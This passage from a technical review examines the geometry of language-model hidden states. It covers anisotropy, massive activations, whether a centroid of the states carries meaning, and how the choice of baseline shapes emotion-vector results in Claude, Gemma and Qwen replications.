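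Such a drift is harmless under an ordinary softmax, but it can reach the hidden states in models that also use the unembeddings as input vectors. According to Shravan, four of the six models in the comparison reuse them this way, and their average cosines range from 0.05 to 0.45. The two that don't, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, have the lowest values, 0.01 and 0.02. This fits the explanation, but six models that differ in many other ways are weak evidence for it.

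Training dynamics explain the uneven spread of representations better than their displacement from zero. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tracked input vectors at successive stages of training. In two families of models that predict the next token, the vectors of frequent tokens moved less than those of rare ones, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and movement. In EuroBERT, which learns to fill in masked words, the correlation was −0.2 for one size and 0.1 for another. They also found that training gradients concentrate in a few directions in which the hidden states already vary. This would stretch the cloud of hidden states along those directions, but it doesn't explain why the cloud's centre moves away from zero.

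The displacement grows during training. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, tracked it in Qwen3-0.6B by dividing the length of the mean vector by the root mean square length of the vectors. This ratio generally rose during training, most clearly in the early and middle layers. Both attention and feed-forward blocks increased it early in training, but later the increase came mainly from the feed-forward blocks. Near the end of training, the mean of the vectors entering layer 27's feed-forward block pointed almost exactly along their dominant direction, with a cosine of about 0.99. When the two align this closely, a principal component analysis that doesn't subtract the mean, such as the one by Ning and colleagues, would show the displacement as its first component.

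Godey and colleagues argued in 2024 that self-attention may produce anisotropy by itself. This could be partly because an attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors from the tokens it attends to. Averaging preserves the component that the vectors share while cancelling much of the variation between them. Suppose 100 vectors share an offset of length 1, and each also has an independent deviation of length 1. Their plain average contains the full offset, but its deviation has a typical length of 0.1. Averaging can therefore enlarge an existing offset relative to the spread, but it can't create one.

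Mamba's running state is highly anisotropic even though the model has no attention. Wagh and Singh suspect this is because Mamba writes every input into its state through much the same projection, pushing all states in a similar direction, but they haven't tested the explanation.

### Massive activations

A few coordinates of some hidden states are thousands of times larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a value that exceeds 100 and is roughly 1,000 or more times the median size in the same layer. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest averages 2,557, while the median is about 0.2. The model's massive activations occur in only two of its 4,096 coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. They appear in layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30.

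These massive activations work like a constant stored in the model's hidden states, because the model depends on their being large but not on their varying. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero, the model's average accuracy on five tests fell from 68.95 to 36.75 per cent. When they instead set each activation to its average value, accuracy was 68.94 per cent.

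Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how they arise in models of the Llama and Qwen families:

1. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every prompt. This turns its state towards a particular trigger direction.
2. An early feed-forward block multiplies two projections of its input by each other. For a state that lies along the trigger direction, the products are enormous in a few coordinates.
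3. The block adds the result to the residual stream, where it stays until one or more late blocks add nearly opposite values and cancel it.
4. In between, normalisation divides the state by its length, which the huge coordinates dominate. What remains is nearly the same vector whatever the token was.
5. Many attention heads direct much of their attention to this constant vector by default. Researchers call the token that receives it an attention sink.

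Whether a token develops massive activations depends far more on its position than on which token it is. In the seven models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested, at least 98 per cent of vocabulary entries developed them when they came first in the text. Full stops and line breaks can develop them in a similar way, because some early heads make these tokens attend mostly to themselves. The details of step 2 are in dispute. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) rejects a simplification in the account of the feed-forward block and finds that a single coordinate of the block's input acts as the switch.

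In a text of 1,000 tokens, a value of 2,557 at the first token adds about 2.6 to that coordinate of the grand mean, over ten times the typical size of a coordinate. One unusual token can shift the mean noticeably even though the other 999 states are unchanged.

This direct effect can't explain the displacement that Adler and colleagues measured in GPT-2. Sun, Chen and colleagues found GPT-2's massive activations only at the first token, which was always a special start marker in Adler and colleagues' measurement. The centroids of ordinary words therefore never included the massive values.

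They may have an indirect effect through attention. Adler and colleagues found that the first position receives about 40 per cent of all attention in GPT-2 and Gemma-2, 49 per cent in Qwen-3-14B and 65 per cent in two Llama models. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that the contributions from such tokens are nearly identical at every position that receives them. Heads that attend to the first token therefore add roughly the same vector to every later state, which shifts those states together. The size of the shift also depends on the length of the added vector, which the attention shares don't measure.

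Some coordinates are large at many tokens, which directly displaces the cloud from zero. Adler and colleagues looked for coordinates whose typical size across the type centroids was more than 15 times the median in at least one layer. They found 10 among GPT-2's 768 coordinates and 25 among Gemma-2's 2,304. They equate these with massive activations, but Sun, Chen and colleagues distinguish the two. In LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B, they found 10 and 25 coordinates, respectively, that were large at many tokens, and none of these held massive activations.

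It is odd that the large values sit in individual coordinates, because rotating the residual stream could spread the same vector over every coordinate without changing the model's output. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes work from 2023 that ruled out LayerNorm and rounding as the cause and pointed to Adam, which rescales each coordinate separately. This would explain why the extreme values line up with single coordinates, but not why the model needs a constant.

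### Defect or useful structure?

Researchers first treated anisotropy as a defect, because it makes unrelated texts look similar and leaves much of the space unused. It does make some measurements unreliable. Holmström and colleagues tested a method that estimates how much a model's representations of different languages overlap, using only the directions that hold 98 per cent of the variance. In Qwen3-8B, two directions hold that much, and most of the information about a text's language lies in the others. Here the uneven spread is a bigger problem than the displacement, so subtracting the mean isn't enough.

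Anisotropy, the uneven spread of representations across directions, doesn't make the model worse at its task. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* compared several versions of Llama with different further training. The most anisotropic version had been trained with labelled examples to recognise which texts belong together, and versions with this kind of training generally did best on tests of word meaning. Holmström and colleagues cite a proof that a perfectly even spread is incompatible with distinct clusters, and a model may need such clusters to keep categories apart.

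In *Embracing Anisotropy*, Roh, Cho and Kim (2026) argue that extreme coordinates hold specialised knowledge. For each of 57 exam subjects, they set one coordinate at a time to zero in every layer to find the one that reduced performance most. Setting that coordinate to zero lowered the average accuracy of Qwen-3-8B from 73.3 to 22.0 per cent. In a version of Gemma-2 2B, they found one coordinate that responds to numbers and mathematical symbols and another to biological terms.

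The fall in accuracy is weak evidence that a coordinate holds specialised knowledge, because setting it to zero removes both its constant part and its variation. In LLaMA2-7B, removing the constant alone was enough to ruin the model's performance. The word-by-word responses are better evidence, because a constant is the same for biology and mathematics. One coordinate can have both a constant part and topic-specific responses. Coordinate 334 of the Gemma model, for example, averages 2,048 at the start marker of a biology question and reaches 130 to 147 on words such as "biology" and "cellular".

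A trained model may also depend on a constant that a slightly different design wouldn't need. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained several versions of a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch. Adding a normalisation step after each block reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, while attention sinks remained about as common and the model predicted text slightly better.

Engineers can also keep the constant and avoid the problems it causes. Cao and colleagues trained models with 4-bit numbers, which are so coarse that a few extreme values can obscure differences among the rest. Late in training, the shared mean made up about 95 per cent of the squared size of a typical extreme value in the deep layers. They therefore rounded the mean and the remainder separately and combined the results. With this change, the loss of Qwen3-0.6B was 1.19 per cent higher than with 16-bit numbers, compared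 with 2.05 per cent for a method from NVIDIA that smooths extreme values without separating the mean.

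## Does the average point mean anything by itself?

An average may not resemble anything that went into it. Suppose someone tosses a coin 4,096 times, writes +1 for heads and −1 for tails, and repeats this many times. The average record is close to 0 at every toss, even though each individual record contains only +1s and −1s. Similarly, there may be no text that produces a state near the grand mean of a model's hidden states, even though that mean lies well away from zero.

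### Why almost nothing lies near the mean

Suppose each of d coordinates varies independently around its mean, following a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve with standard deviation σ. A point's squared distance from the mean is the sum of d squared deviations, which average σ² each, so the squared distance is about dσ² and the distance is about σ√d. Large and small deviations mostly balance out in such a long sum, and the standard deviation of the distance is only about 0.71σ, however large d is.

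For a Gaussian with d = 4,096 dimensions and σ = 1, the typical distance from the mean is 64, and nearly all points lie between 62 and 66. Fewer than one in 10⁵⁰⁰ lies within half the typical distance. The points form a thin shell around a nearly empty interior, even though the density is highest at the mean, because the region near the centre has so little volume. Halving a ball's radius divides its volume by 2⁴⁰⁹⁶.

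The midpoint of two samples isn't on the shell either. Their deviations partly cancel, so the midpoint lies 64/√2, or about 45, from the mean, about 26 standard deviations inside the shell. The samples are about 91 apart, so the midpoint is as far from each of them as it is from the mean.

The samples' distances from any fixed point concentrate around a single value, so a shell around the mean doesn't make the mean special. For a point at distance r from the mean, that value is about √(r² + dσ²).

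Real hidden states have correlated coordinates, which makes the shell thicker. If a Gaussian cloud varied equally in two directions and not at all in the others, 22 per cent of its points would lie within half the typical (root mean square) distance from the centre. In Qwen3-8B, two directions hold nearly all the variance, so the states may not form a thin shell.

### Asking a model to define the centroid

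The best-known attempt to find out what a model's average point means is a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. *Mapping the semantic void* (mwatkins, 2023) examined the input vectors of GPT-J, an open model with 50,257 tokens and 4,096 coordinates per vector. The vectors have a length of about 2, and their centroid, or average point, is at a distance of 1.718 from zero. Nearly all of them lie at a distance of about 1 from the centroid. The tokens seemed to mwatkins to occupy a special zone where two shells intersect, one around zero and the other around the centroid.

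mwatkins then explored the space between and beyond the tokens by constructing vectors in random directions at chosen distances from the centroid. Each vector took the place of a word in the prompt "A typical definition of '…' is". The survey covered 112 distances, from 0.018 to 22,026, with 100 vectors at each.

| Distance from the centroid | Common definitions |
|---|---|
| 0 | "a person who is not a member of a group" |
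| 0.5 | a member of a group, sometimes of people who are all the same |
| About 1, where the tokens lie | group members, people with authority, states of being, being able to do something |
| 1.2 to 2.4 | the same, plus royalty, religious groups, holes, animals and eventually plants |
| 5 to 10 | the greatest variety, with many small, round, flat or pointed objects |
| Over 500 | a member of a group with some common characteristic |

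mwatkins described this as a crude ontology, arranged in layers around the centroid, and invited explanations.

*Mapping the semantic void II* follows straight lines from the centroid through the vectors of ten ordinary words. On the line through "broccoli", GPT-J defines the vector as a group member up to a distance of 0.5, and briefly as a member of the British royal family. From 0.53 to 145 it describes a vegetable or plant, although the real token lies at 0.996. Beyond that, it defines the vector as a group member again. The direction from the centroid therefore determines the meaning over a wide range of distances, but up to about halfway to the words, the definitions are generic whatever the direction.

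The sequel also follows the lines between pairs of words. The midpoints lie about 0.7 from the centroid, as they would if the words were independent Gaussian samples at distance 1. Along a line, the definition usually switches near the middle without blending the two meanings. For example, between "radio" and "laundry" it changes from a broadcast station to a place where people buy or sell things, and then to a place where clothes are washed. One of the rare blends, between "Laos" and "trumpet", was defined as a kind of trumpet from the traditional music of Laos and Cambodia.

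*What’s up with all the non-Mormons?* (2024) extends the experiment to fifteen other models from the GPT-2, Pythia, OpenLLaMa, Mistral and StableLM series. Group membership was the most common theme in their definitions. Eight of the sixteen models, counting GPT-J, defined some vectors as a person who isn't a member of the Mormon church. But the definitions of the centroid varied. Pythia 2.8b gave "a thing that is not a thing", and Pythia 6.9b gave a delicate piece of wood, bone or metal that serves as a handle or a point. After a small change in the wording of the prompt, GPT-J defined its centroid as a person who *is* a member of a group, the opposite of its earlier answer.

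### How much the critics explain

Several readers pointed out that the two shells follow from geometry. One, leogao, generated 10,000 random points in 1,000 dimensions, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate. The points lie about 100 from zero and 32 from their centroid, which looks like two shells although there is only one Gaussian cloud. GPT-J's figures fit the same pattern. If the centroid is 1.718 from zero and the tokens are 1 from the centroid, the token vectors should have length √(1.718² + 1²), or 1.99, and be √2, or 1.41, apart. mwatkins had measured about 2 and 1.419, and accepted the objection.

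The shell is thicker than geometry alone would make it. If the coordinates were independent, GPT-J's distances from the centroid would have a standard deviation of 0.011, but *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* reports 0.082. Some tokens lie much closer to the centroid than others, the closest at a distance of 0.06. Many of these are "glitch tokens", odd strings such as "SolidGoldMagikarp" that GPT models often can't repeat. The usual explanation is that they hardly occur in the training text, so training barely moved their vectors from their random starting values. If so, the real tokens nearest the centroid are largely ones the model never learned to use.

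A second objection is that the model gives much the same definitions when there is nothing to define. When the prompt contains an empty pair of quotation marks and no artificial vector, GPT-J answers with a member of a group of people who share a characteristic. Pythia 2.8b and 12b answer with the person who isn't a Mormon, and the base version of GPT-4 answers "a person who is not a member of the clergy". The definitions produced at the centroid therefore needn't come from anything stored there. They may be what a model writes when the prompt calls for a definition but contains nothing identifiable to define.

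The third objection concerns normalisation, which could make an inserted vector unreadable. One conjecture is that GPT-J finds the word it should define in two steps:

1. An early attention head adds a marker to the word's vector, which identifies it as the word to define.
2. At the end of the prompt, a later head searches for the marker and copies information from that position.

The marker has a limited size, because attention weights can't exceed 1. Suppose it has length 1 and is at right angles to the word's vector. It then makes up 45 per cent of the length of the normalised sum if the word's vector has length 2, but only 0.1 per cent if the word's vector has length 1,000. In the second case, the later head would have nothing to copy, and the model would write a definition that doesn't match any particular word.

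*What's up with all the non-Mormons?* argues that the empty-string results rule out a central role for normalisation, since those prompts contain only ordinary tokens. But the two objections are compatible. The model has to guess when an empty string gives it no word to read, and it may also have to guess when an enormous vector prevents it from reading the word that is there. Normalisation isn't needed to explain the vagueness at the centroid, because averaging 50,257 vectors cancels most of what distinguishes one word from another.

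Normalisation also helps to explain a contrast that mwatkins reported. Vectors at a fixed distance from zero showed no layers, and random vectors only 0.05 from zero produced as much variety as vectors 1.7 from the centroid. Normalisation before the first block stretches even a very short vector to full length, so a small step from zero can produce any direction, but a step of 0.05 from the centroid turns the vector by less than 2 degrees. A step of 0.5 in a random direction turns it by about 16 degrees, a step of 5 by 71 and a step of 100 by 89. The direction hardly changes beyond a distance of about 10, so the return of the group members beyond 500 must be due to the vector's length.

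The definitions depend heavily on the prompt. When the prompt began "According to the dictionary", the model defined about 90 per cent of the vectors at distance 0.1 from the centroid as "to be" or "to become", and none as a person in a group. One commenter attributed the strangely specific answers to always choosing the most probable next word. Each word in "a member of the Church of" is likely given the words before it, but few words can follow the whole phrase, so the model reaches a rare phrase through a series of likely words.

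These objections refute the claims about shells and a layered ontology, but not the finding that vectors within about half a unit of GPT-J's centroid don't work as any particular word. That finding doesn't make the centroid special, since very distant vectors and an empty string have a similar effect. The centroid also depends on the vocabulary, because it counts every token once. Another commenter noted that a hundred near-synonyms for snow would pull it towards snow. All these experiments concern input vectors, so they don't show how the mean of the hidden states at a later layer would behave.

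### A mean that carries information

The model CLIP places images and captions in a common space. Its training rewards a high cosine similarity between an image and its own caption and a low one between the image and other captions. In *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, Levi and Gilboa (2025) used a standard set of captioned photographs to study a version whose vectors have 512 coordinates. They studied the vectors before CLIP scales them to the same length.

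The image vectors form one hollow ellipsoid and the caption vectors another, and two coordinates separate them perfectly. The image vectors lie 7.59 from their mean on average, with a standard deviation of 0.44, and none lies near it. Neither ellipsoid is centred on zero. The mean image vector is 0.94 times as far from zero as a typical image vector is from that mean, and for captions the ratio is 1.03.

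However, the shells don't match those of a Gaussian cloud. After Levi and Gilboa rescaled the vectors to give every direction equal variance, the average distance from the mean was about 22, close to the expected √512. But the standard deviation of the distances was over 4, compared with 0.71 for independent Gaussian coordinates.

Levi and Gilboa define an item's conformity as its average cosine similarity to all the other items of its kind. Computing this for every item in a set of 5,000 takes about 12.5 million comparisons, but there is a short cut. If all vectors w have the same length L and their mean is m, then for any vector v

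average of cos(v, w) = cos(v, m) × (length of m) / L

so a single comparison with the mean is enough. In CLIP the lengths are only roughly equal, but the two measures have a correlation of 0.9998 for both images and captions. The offsets from zero predict that conformity should be 0.68 times the cosine with the mean for images and 0.72 times for captions. The fitted factors are 0.68 and 0.71.

This correlation is almost guaranteed mathematically, since any set of vectors with similar lengths and a mean away from zero would show it. The link between conformity and what people would call typical is less obvious, and the evidence for it consists of examples. Images with high conformity show common scenes that could be anywhere, while those with low conformity show distinctive people or objects. Levi and Gilboa also used conformity to compare image generators. Images from Glide had higher conformity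 than those from unCLIP, and real photographs were more varied than either.

They also offer a reason why CLIP would give common items vectors that point close to the direction of the mean. During training, every caption except an image's own counts as wrong, even when it would fit. CLIP may therefore be penalised for placing a picture of a dog on a beach near the caption of a similar picture. A vector that points roughly towards the mean is moderately similar to everything, which limits the penalty. To test whether the offset from zero is useful, the researchers moved the image ellipsoid towards zero and away from it. CLIP's loss was lowest near the ellipsoid's actual position. Moving it to zero improved the score on images that CLIP already matched correctly, but worsened it on those it got wrong.

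In CLIP, the direction from zero to the mean can show which items are typical, although no image or caption lies near the mean. If an analyst first subtracted the mean from every vector, the new mean would be zero and would no longer define a direction.

### What the network does between clusters

CLIP's mean is a useful reference point for researchers, but its usefulness doesn't show how a network would process a state at the mean. In several experiments on language models, researchers have tested intermediate states directly by putting them into a running model.

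In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the states of two prompts after the first layer and moved from one to the other in 50 steps. At each step they ran the remaining layers and measured how far the final state was from where it started. With unrelated prompts, the final state barely changed at first, jumped near the middle and then barely changed again. With similar prompts, such as two that were identical except that one ended with "mist" and the other with "dust", it changed steadily in the smallest model. The jumps were sharper in larger models and later in training, and models with random weights had almost none. A state halfway between two unrelated prompts is therefore unstable, because a small push to either side can decide the outcome. The researchers saw similar results in several other model families, but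 not in Gemma.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, mapped regions where the layers of Llama, OLMo and Qwen models reduce small errors. They drew a circle around the origin through a real hidden state, sent the points on the circle through one or more layers and measured how far neighbouring points moved apart. Regions where neighbours stay close together are called basins. Real states lie in basins, and between two real states there is usually a barrier, where the layers push neighbouring points apart.

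They then made artificial states from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real ones. These fell within the broad region that real states occupy, but pairs of them generally had no barrier between them. Many also became shorter after passing through a layer, whereas real states tend to get longer. Given one real and one artificial state, picking the one that lengthened more as the real one was correct 96.5 per cent of the time in Qwen, 98.3 per cent in Llama and 99.7 per cent in OLMo, each at its best layer. A network can therefore respond quite differently to real and artificial states even when their mean and spread match.

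As the artificial states passed through more layers, their growth became more like that of real states. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as the network moving the artificial states back towards natural regions. Da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) provide related evidence in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They found that a disturbance has more effect when it is concentrated in one direction that represents a concept than when the same amount is spread over many such directions, and they replicated this for one type of direction in six models. A network with this property would suppress diffuse noise while still responding to a clear change in a single concept.

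Reasoning models also tend to treat a mixture of input tokens as if it were mostly one token. In a method called soft thinking, a model receives a weighted average of token vectors instead of a single token, in the hope that it will follow several lines of reasoning at once. In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) examined nearly a million such steps in the model QwQ-32B and found that its predictions were almost the same as if it had received only the most probable token. When they mixed two tokens with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, traces of both appeared in the first two or three layers, but the token with the larger weight increasingly dominated after that.

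A state between two others doesn't always produce the same answer as one of them. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged the states for each answer. The seven averages form a loop in the order of the week. When the researchers moved a state along the loop from one day to another, the answer passed through the days between. When they moved it in a straight line, the answer jumped between days that aren't adjacent. In some of their tasks, which also covered months, letters and ages, tokens unrelated to the task became more likely near the midpoint than any single valid answer. The average of all seven days would lie inside the loop and wouldn't represent any day.

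An intermediate state can also represent uncertainty instead of an intermediate value. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of random numbers, and the model learned to predict numbers with the same average and spread. They took the model's mean state for lists that averaged 300 and for lists that averaged 700, both with a standard deviation of 100. Moving a state halfway from the first mean to the second made the predictions average about 500, but with a standard deviation much larger than 100. The states for different averages lie on a curve, and the straight line between two of them does not follow that curve.

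None of these experiments tests the grand mean itself. Every point on the circles that Finlayson and colleagues used is as far from zero as a real state, while the grand mean is closer to zero than real states are on average. They found separate basins for English, Chinese and Greek, so the mean over multilingual text could lie between basins or in the basin of the most common language.

The mean of a much narrower set of states can work as a location. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes a method that divides the hidden states of Gemma-2-2B into 32,000 local regions, each with its own centroid. When the researchers tried to steer the model's output towards the concept a region represents, moving a state part of the way to the centroid scored 0.24 on average, while adding the centroid to the state as a direction scored 0.12. A local centroid has real states around it, but the average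 of all the regions may not.

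## How is a baseline measured, and what does the choice change?

A mean can be a useful baseline even if no text produces a state near it. Its position depends on the texts, layer and tokens used to compute it, and researchers who use the same method often choose these differently. In 2026, several groups repeated Sofroniew and colleagues' emotion study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on open models, and their work shows how much these choices matter.

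### From texts to an average

Sofroniew and colleagues produced their emotion vectors as follows:

1. They had Claude write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotions, or 205,200 stories in all.
2. They recorded the hidden states at every layer, and took most of their results from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.
3. They averaged the states within each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
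4. They averaged the results over the 1,200 stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean across emotions.
5. They removed from the emotion vectors the main directions in which emotionally neutral transcripts vary, enough to cover 50 per cent of the variance.

The best layer differs between models. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for the same 171 emotions at nearly every layer of two smaller models. They compared the direction in which the vectors vary most with human ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is). In Apertus-8B, the correlation was near zero in the first half of the network and passed 0.6 at layer 21 of 32. In Gemma-4-E4B, it peaked between layers 13 and 16 of 42 and collapsed around layer 18. A layer two thirds of the way through would therefore suit Apertus-8B but not Gemma-4-E4B.

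Starting at the 50th token also leaves out the first token, where massive activations usually occur. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a single value of 2,557 raises that coordinate's standard deviation to about 81, so it distorts measures of variance even more than it shifts the mean. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction accounted for 97 per cent of the variance in a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, but only 3 per cent once they dropped the first position. In Qwen-2.5-7B, one direction still accounted for 99.7 per cent after they dropped it, perhaps partly because of the massive activations that Sun and colleagues found at full stops and line breaks.

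An analyst who can't identify the outliers in advance can use the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the states. The mean minimises the total squared distance, so a few extreme states can move it a long way. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) compares the two in 19 models of text, images and biological sequences. The mean and median agreed closely in 15 models. In the other four, the mean was 1.7 to 5.5 times as long as the median. In three of those four, it also pointed in a clearly different direction, and the cosine similarity between the two was 0.29 to 0.72.

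### How precise is the average?

Suppose that an analyst averages n independent states. In each coordinate, the expected squared error of the average is that coordinate's variance divided by n. Adding up the coordinates gives

E‖estimate − mean‖² = tr(Σ)/n

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the states and tr(Σ), its trace, is the sum of the variances. If each of 4,096 coordinates has a variance of 1, an average of 100 states typically misses the true mean by 6.4, and an average of 10,000 states by 0.64.

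Tokens from one document aren't independent. They share a topic and a style, and attention carries information from earlier tokens into later ones. If each document supplies m tokens and the average correlation between two of them is ρ, then N tokens are worth only

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 1,000 documents of 500 tokens and a correlation of 0.1, half a million tokens are worth about 9,800. Making the documents longer could never raise this above 10,000, whereas doubling their number would double it.

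An emotion vector is a small difference between two large averages, so an error that is negligible relative to the averages can be large relative to the vector. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random error is nearly at right angles to the true vector. If the error is as long as the true vector, the estimate points about 45 degrees away from the truth. Van der Ben and colleagues used nine stories per emotion, while Sofroniew and colleagues used 1,200. If the stories were independent and equally variable, the typical error would be 11.5 times as large with nine stories as with 1,200.

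The 1,200 stories aren't independent either, since they share 100 topics. But every emotion has the same topics, so subtracting the mean across emotions removes anything a topic adds equally to all of them. A random sample of stories for each emotion would leave some of that effect in place.

### What zero means after subtracting a mean

Let μ₁, …, μ_K be the average states for K emotions and m their mean. Subtracting m from each gives the emotion vectors μ₁ − m, …, μ_K − m, which always sum to Km − Km = 0. Their zero point therefore corresponds to m, the average of the emotions on the list.

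In a two-dimensional example, the average states for three emotions are (13, 2) for joy, (7, 0) for sadness and (7, 4) for anger. Their mean is (9, 2), and subtracting it gives the vectors (4, 0), (−2, −2) and (−2, 2). Adding a fourth emotion, fear, at (5, 2) moves the mean to (8, 2). This changes each of the other three vectors by (1, 0), although the model and the original stories are the same. The table also includes a neutral text at (10, 2) and a corpus mean at (11, 1).

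| Baseline | Joy | Sadness | Anger | Cosine of sadness and anger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of three emotions, (9, 2) | (4, 0) | (−2, −2) | (−2, 2) | 0 |
| Mean of four emotions, (8, 2) | (5, 0) | (−1, −2) | (−1, 2) | −0.6 |
| Neutral text, (10, 2) | (3, 0) | (−3, −2) | (−3, 2) | 0.38 |
| Corpus mean, (11, 1) | (2, 1) | (−4, −1) | (−4, 3) | 0.63 |

The choice of baseline determines whether sadness and anger look unrelated, opposed or similar, but it doesn't change the difference between them, which is (0, 4) in every row. With either emotion mean as the baseline, the neutral text looks slightly joyful, because it lies further in the direction of joy than either mean does.

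Adding an emotion to a list of K emotions moves the mean by 1/(K + 1) of the distance between the old mean and the new emotion. One more emotion would therefore barely move the mean of a list of 171, but using a different list might move it noticeably. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, sadness, happiness and surprise. Its zero point is the average of four unpleasant emotions, one pleasant emotion and surprise.

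The list of 171 emotions also leans negative. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, which repeats the procedure on Gemma 2 27B, finds 93 of them on the negative side of the main valence axis. The replication also compared the positions of 161 emotions with human ratings of the same words, to test whether the lean came from the model or the list. The positions were no more negative than the ratings predicted, so the lean comes from the list.

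Some choices of contrast change a vector's length but not its direction. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) studied eight emotions in two small Qwen2.5 models and subtracted from each emotion the mean of the other seven. The result is exactly 8/7 of what they would have got by subtracting the mean of all eight, so every vector has the same direction either way. Measuring joy against sadness alone would change its direction. In the example above, it gives (6, 2) instead of (4, 0).

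A baseline averaged over a broad vocabulary depends less on a hand-picked list of related concepts. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) studied how similarly eight models represent 5,000 common nouns. Before computing cosines, they subtracted the mean over all 5,000 nouns, separately for each model, layer and prompt template. This places the average noun in that template at zero and removes whatever the template adds equally to every noun.

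In the procedure that van der Ben and colleagues describe, they project out the neutral directions and then run the analysis without subtracting the mean across emotions. Skipping that subtraction would distort the cosines between their emotion vectors, but they don't report those cosines. Their valence correlations are unaffected, because ordinary principal component analysis subtracts the mean of whatever vectors it receives.

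### Removing the directions in which neutral texts vary

Removing a direction derived from the neutral transcripts sets every emotion vector's component along it to zero. The vectors still add up to zero, so the transcripts don't supply a new zero point.

The removal can erase real differences. If neutral texts in the example varied only along the second coordinate, removing it would turn both sadness and anger into (−2, 0), so no score based on these vectors could tell them apart. Researchers therefore have to check for each model whether the step helps or harms. Sofroniew and colleagues found that it reduced fluctuations from token to token, but their qualitative findings also held without it. Results from the other studies are more varied.

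| Model | Measure | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | Correlation with human valence ratings | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Correlation with human arousal ratings | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Emotion recognition (AUROC) | 0.616 | 0.883 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Emotion recognition (AUROC) | 0.611 | 0.891 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Cosine of valence and sentiment directions, tweets | 0.08 | 0.72 |
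| Qwen2.5-3B | Cosine of valence and sentiment directions, tweets | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Accuracy of a sentiment probe, tweets | 88.7% | 88.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy of a sentiment probe, tweets | 90.7% | 90.1% |

AUROC is the probability that a text with the emotion scores higher than a text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Arousal is how activated an emotion is; fury, for example, is higher in arousal than gloom.

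Removing the main directions of variance in the neutral texts took out 18 per cent of the variance among the emotion vectors in Gemma and changed the results only slightly. In the Qwen models, it turned near-useless emotion scores into good ones. Khan and colleagues found that a single direction held more than 99 per cent of the variance in their neutral texts at the layers they chose, so any threshold from 30 to 70 per cent would have removed only that direction.

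Massive activations are a likely source of the dominant direction. Khan and colleagues averaged over all the ordinary tokens of short online comments, including the first, whereas the Gemma replication started at the 50th token. A value of 2,500 at the first token adds 250 to the average of a 10-token comment but only 25 to that of a 100-token one. The dominant direction may therefore have reflected a comment's length more than its content.

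The sentiment probes didn't benefit, probably because they could already cancel a nuisance shared by the emotion scores. Each probe received all eight scores and learned a weight for each. A researcher who reads only one emotion vector can't cancel the nuisance this way.

*Reading Between The Lines* (2026), which simulates legal proceedings, applies the recipe to 23 emotions with 250 neutral stories. On stories not used to extract the vectors, the correct emotion had an average rank of 3.9 after the removal, compared with 12 for guessing. The finished vectors therefore distinguish the emotions better than chance, but without the same test on the uncleaned vectors, we can't tell how much the removal contributed.

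### What carries over to other models and texts

Valence replicates well. In Claude, the first principal component of the emotion vectors correlates at 0.81 with human ratings. The correlation was 0.72 for Gemma 2 27B at a layer fixed in advance, and the highest across all layers was 0.76 for Apertus-8B and 0.83 for Gemma-4-E4B. Part of this comes from the words alone, since averaging Gemma 2's fixed input vectors over the same stories, without running the network, gave a correlation of 0.48.

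Arousal depends much more on the materials. Gemma 2 27B's correlation for arousal was 0.67, close to Claude's 0.66, but the median correlation fell to 0.43 when the replication used random sets of 27 emotions. The smaller sets moved the zero point and also changed which differences among emotions were largest. Van der Ben and colleagues ran both of their models on two sets of stories. Neither model's correlation for arousal exceeded 0.21 with stories by Apertus, but the two reached 0.45 and 0.41 with stories by Gemma.

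Xing and colleagues measured the influence of the source material, using stories from three models and four sets of images. They compared the pattern of similarities among the six emotions across sources and across models. The median correlation was 0.95 between different models using the same source, but 0.66 between different sources in the same model. The texts or images that an analyst averages can therefore affect this pattern more than the choice of model does.

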